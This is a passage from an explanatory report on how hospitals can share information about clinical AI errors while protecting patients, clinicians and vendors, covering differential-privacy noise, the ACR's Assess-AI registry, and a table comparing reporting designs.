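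The platform also kept the raw data on images and AI findings for only 30 days. The team extracted the second site's data after that and could not re-analyse them, so the study reports these two measures for one site only. Local analysis protects patients partly because data does not accumulate elsewhere, but someone still has to keep the data long enough to investigate an alarm.

Other hospitals also receive a trend instead of individual cases. They might learn that a product began reporting fewer collapsed lungs in June, but they would have to examine their own X-rays to find out why.

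### Published counts with added noise

A network that publishes only counts can add random noise to them, so that readers cannot tell whether any particular report is included. In this technique, called differential privacy, a smaller value of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) gives more protection. At ε = 0.5, adding or removing one report changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

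One report can change a count by at most 1, so the network draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε = 2. This distribution usually gives small numbers and occasionally large ones. Its standard deviation is √2 × 2, or about 2.8, and 95% of the draws fall within 6 of zero. A true count of 300 would usually appear as something between 294 and 306, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose, but a true count of 3 could appear as anything from −3 to 9.

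The effect on a detailed table is worse. If 1,000 reports were scattered by chance over 8,640 combinations, only about two combinations would contain three or more reports. About 7,700 would be empty, but the noise would give roughly 860 of these a published count of three or more, so anyone looking for clusters would find hundreds of false ones.

Adding noise therefore works better for common errors, such as allergies missing from draft notes, than for rare and serious ones. It would have hidden the two strokes in the TruDi reports.

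Repeated publication weakens the protection. If the network released a running total every month with fresh noise, a report from January would appear in 12 releases. The parameters would add up to 6, and the factor of 1.65 would become about 400. Publishing a separate count of each month's new reports avoids this.

Concealing a hospital's participation also takes much more noise than concealing a single report. If one hospital filed 40 of the reports, the network would need to add 40 times as much noise. The standard deviation would then be about 113, enough to make even a count of 300 unreliable.

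### The radiology registry

The American College of Radiology, the professional body for American radiologists, launched a registry called Assess-AI in November 2024 to track how imaging AI performs in hospitals. The registry combines central monitoring with local investigation.

According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, hospitals send four kinds of data:

- Technical information about the imaging study.
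- The AI's result.
- The patient's demographics.
- The text of the radiologist's report.

Software at the hospital prepares the data and helps to remove identifiers, and staff can preview everything before it leaves. The hospital remains responsible for checking that the identifiers are gone. The registry requires only one item of protected health information, the date of the study, which can link a fall in performance to an update or a new scanner. HIPAA's safe harbor method would not allow the full date, but organisations joining the ACR's registries sign a business associate agreement, which gives the ACR a legal basis for handling it.

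A large language model then reads each radiologist's report and answers a question such as whether the report mentions bleeding in the brain. The registry records whether the answer agrees with the AI's result. No radiologist checks the language model's answers individually, and the American College of Radiology acknowledges that such models can make things up, so some of the disagreements may be the language model's mistakes.

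#### What hospitals get back

Each month, a hospital can compare its agreement rate for a particular product with the national rate. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) states that organisations cannot see one another's figures. If disagreements increase, staff can download the cases and, behind the hospital's firewall, match the codes to patients. In *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), two of whom work for the College, describe a local app that then shows a reviewer the image, the report and the AI's result together.

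This division of labour works well because the registry can see that a product is doing worse in one hospital than elsewhere, and the hospital can examine the patients without identifying them to the registry or anyone else.

The AI and the radiologist can agree and both be wrong, though, and the registry counts an agreement even when both miss a fracture. Automation bias could even improve the figures, since a radiologist who copies the AI's mistakes is recorded as agreeing with it.

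Agreement rates can also look high because most scans are normal. If 20 of 1,000 scans show bleeding and the radiologists find all 20, software that never flags anything will still agree with them 98% of the time. A hospital therefore needs separate rates for positive and negative scans. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports on a study at Northwell Health, separate from the registry, in which software for finding blood clots in the lungs agreed with radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 scans. The rate was 98.18% for negative scans and 93.75% for positive ones. They disagreed on about 700 scans, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the software or the radiologist was right.

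#### Participation and findings

The registry supports 12 uses of AI, including detecting collapsed lungs and neck fractures, according to a 2026 announcement by the American College of Radiology (ACR). The list does not include detecting broken wrists. Fees range from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest, plus $500 for organisations new to the ACR's registries.

Participation in the registry started slowly. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were sending data in full and dozens more were joining. By then, 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined ARCH-AI, the ACR's recognition programme for good AI practice. Coombs and colleagues list contributing to the registry among the programme's criteria, but most members evidently were not yet doing so in full.

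The registry's benefits are still hard to judge. The ACR's 2026 announcement promotes a journal article about the registry's technical design, and Coombs and colleagues illustrate its value with hypothetical cases, such as a scanner upgrade that lowers the agreement rate. These sources explain how the registry could find a fault but do not identify a product in which it has found one. The public would learn more if the ACR published how many investigations the registry had prompted and what caused the disagreements.

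A new accreditation scheme may increase participation in the registry, because joining could help hospitals meet the scheme's monitoring standard. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that 10 pilot sites will start in early 2027. The ACR will assess how they test AI, train staff and continuously monitor performance. The scheme will cover some software that the FDA does not regulate.

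### Proposals for sharing more

Joyce and colleagues see the radiology registry as a model for other kinds of clinical AI because it can protect organisations' privacy as well as patients'. Copying it for AI scribes would be difficult, because the radiology registry can compare the AI's result with a radiologist's report, whereas a scribe's draft usually becomes the record itself. A registry could compare the draft with the signed note, but it would find only the errors that doctors noticed and corrected.

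They also suggest that hospitals share parts of their existing inventories of AI tools, which can include each tool's version, its known risks and how the hospital monitors it. Each hospital could mark what it was willing to share and with whom, and software could automate most of the process. This would help a hospital find others with the same product and version, though an inventory lists only the risks someone has noticed.

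Hospitals can also talk to one another in learning networks, such as the Health AI Partnership, or in user groups that vendors run. A vendor's group reaches the customers who need to know about a problem with the product, but a hospital may hesitate to describe an injury in front of a company it could later face in court.

Broader AI proposals mostly deal with other industries or with the companies that build the models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting for widely used AI models and suggests that existing regulators could act on the findings. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts ranked sharing incidents and threats as the field's second most important priority. They were thinking mainly of attacks on AI systems. Their support for trusted channels is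 relevant to hospitals, but it doesn't settle how much of a patient's record hospitals should share through them.

Outside health care too, Sidhu and colleagues consider how to balance comprehensive user data with privacy an open problem, and they find no widely adopted system for reporting AI near misses. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Hospitals that adopt automatic monitoring should therefore keep an easy way for staff to report.

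Pustozerova and colleagues add that incident reports can leak data and that attackers may target the systems that store them. A central collection of full recordings and charts would be an obvious target, which is a good reason to keep the raw evidence in hospitals.

### Protecting hospitals and vendors

A design that hides the patient can still expose everyone else involved.

| Design | Does it hide the patient? | Does it protect the clinician and hospital? | Does it protect the vendor? |
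|---|---|---|---|
| Coded fields | Yes, if the categories are broad enough | Partly; an unusual type of hospital is easy to recognise | No, if the form names the product |
| Intermediary | Yes, in what it publishes | Yes, in what it publishes; protection from penalties needs a regulator or a law | Only if it leaves out the product |
| Invented case | Yes | Mostly, since the case need not reveal where it came from | No; anyone with the product can repeat the test |
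| Local analysis | Yes | Yes from outsiders, but not from the hospital's own managers | Only if the shared results leave out the product |
| Counts with noise | Yes | Not if one hospital filed many reports | No, if the error is common |
| Radiology registry | Yes, apart from the study date | Yes from other hospitals, but not from the hospital's own managers | Partly; the national overview combines all vendors |

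Coded fields and noisy counts mainly protect patient privacy. An intermediary or a registry does more to protect hospitals, because it can receive a report without telling other hospitals who sent it. None of these designs prevents a patient's lawyer from obtaining a hospital's original records.

Clinicians may worry more about their own managers than about strangers. The American College of Radiology lets organisations filter the registry's results by clinician. This could help hospitals find radiologists who need training, but it could also make radiologists reluctant to disagree with the AI. Hospitals could reduce that risk by treating a disagreement as a reason to look at the scan rather than a mark against the radiologist.

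Unlike patients, vendors need to be identifiable, because a warning that does not name the product is of little use. A network can still treat a vendor fairly by giving it time to respond and by publishing the number of errors alongside how often hospitals used the product.

Hospitals could also combine several designs. For the missing allergy, the hospital could give the details to an intermediary, and the intermediary could turn them into an invented conversation. Other hospitals could run the conversation through their own scribes and report only which scribe version they used and how many times the allergy disappeared. Nobody outside the first hospital and the intermediary would need to know who the man was, who signed his note or where he was treated. The vendor's product would be identifiable, and a contract that bans publishing test results could still stop the hospitals from sharing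 their results.
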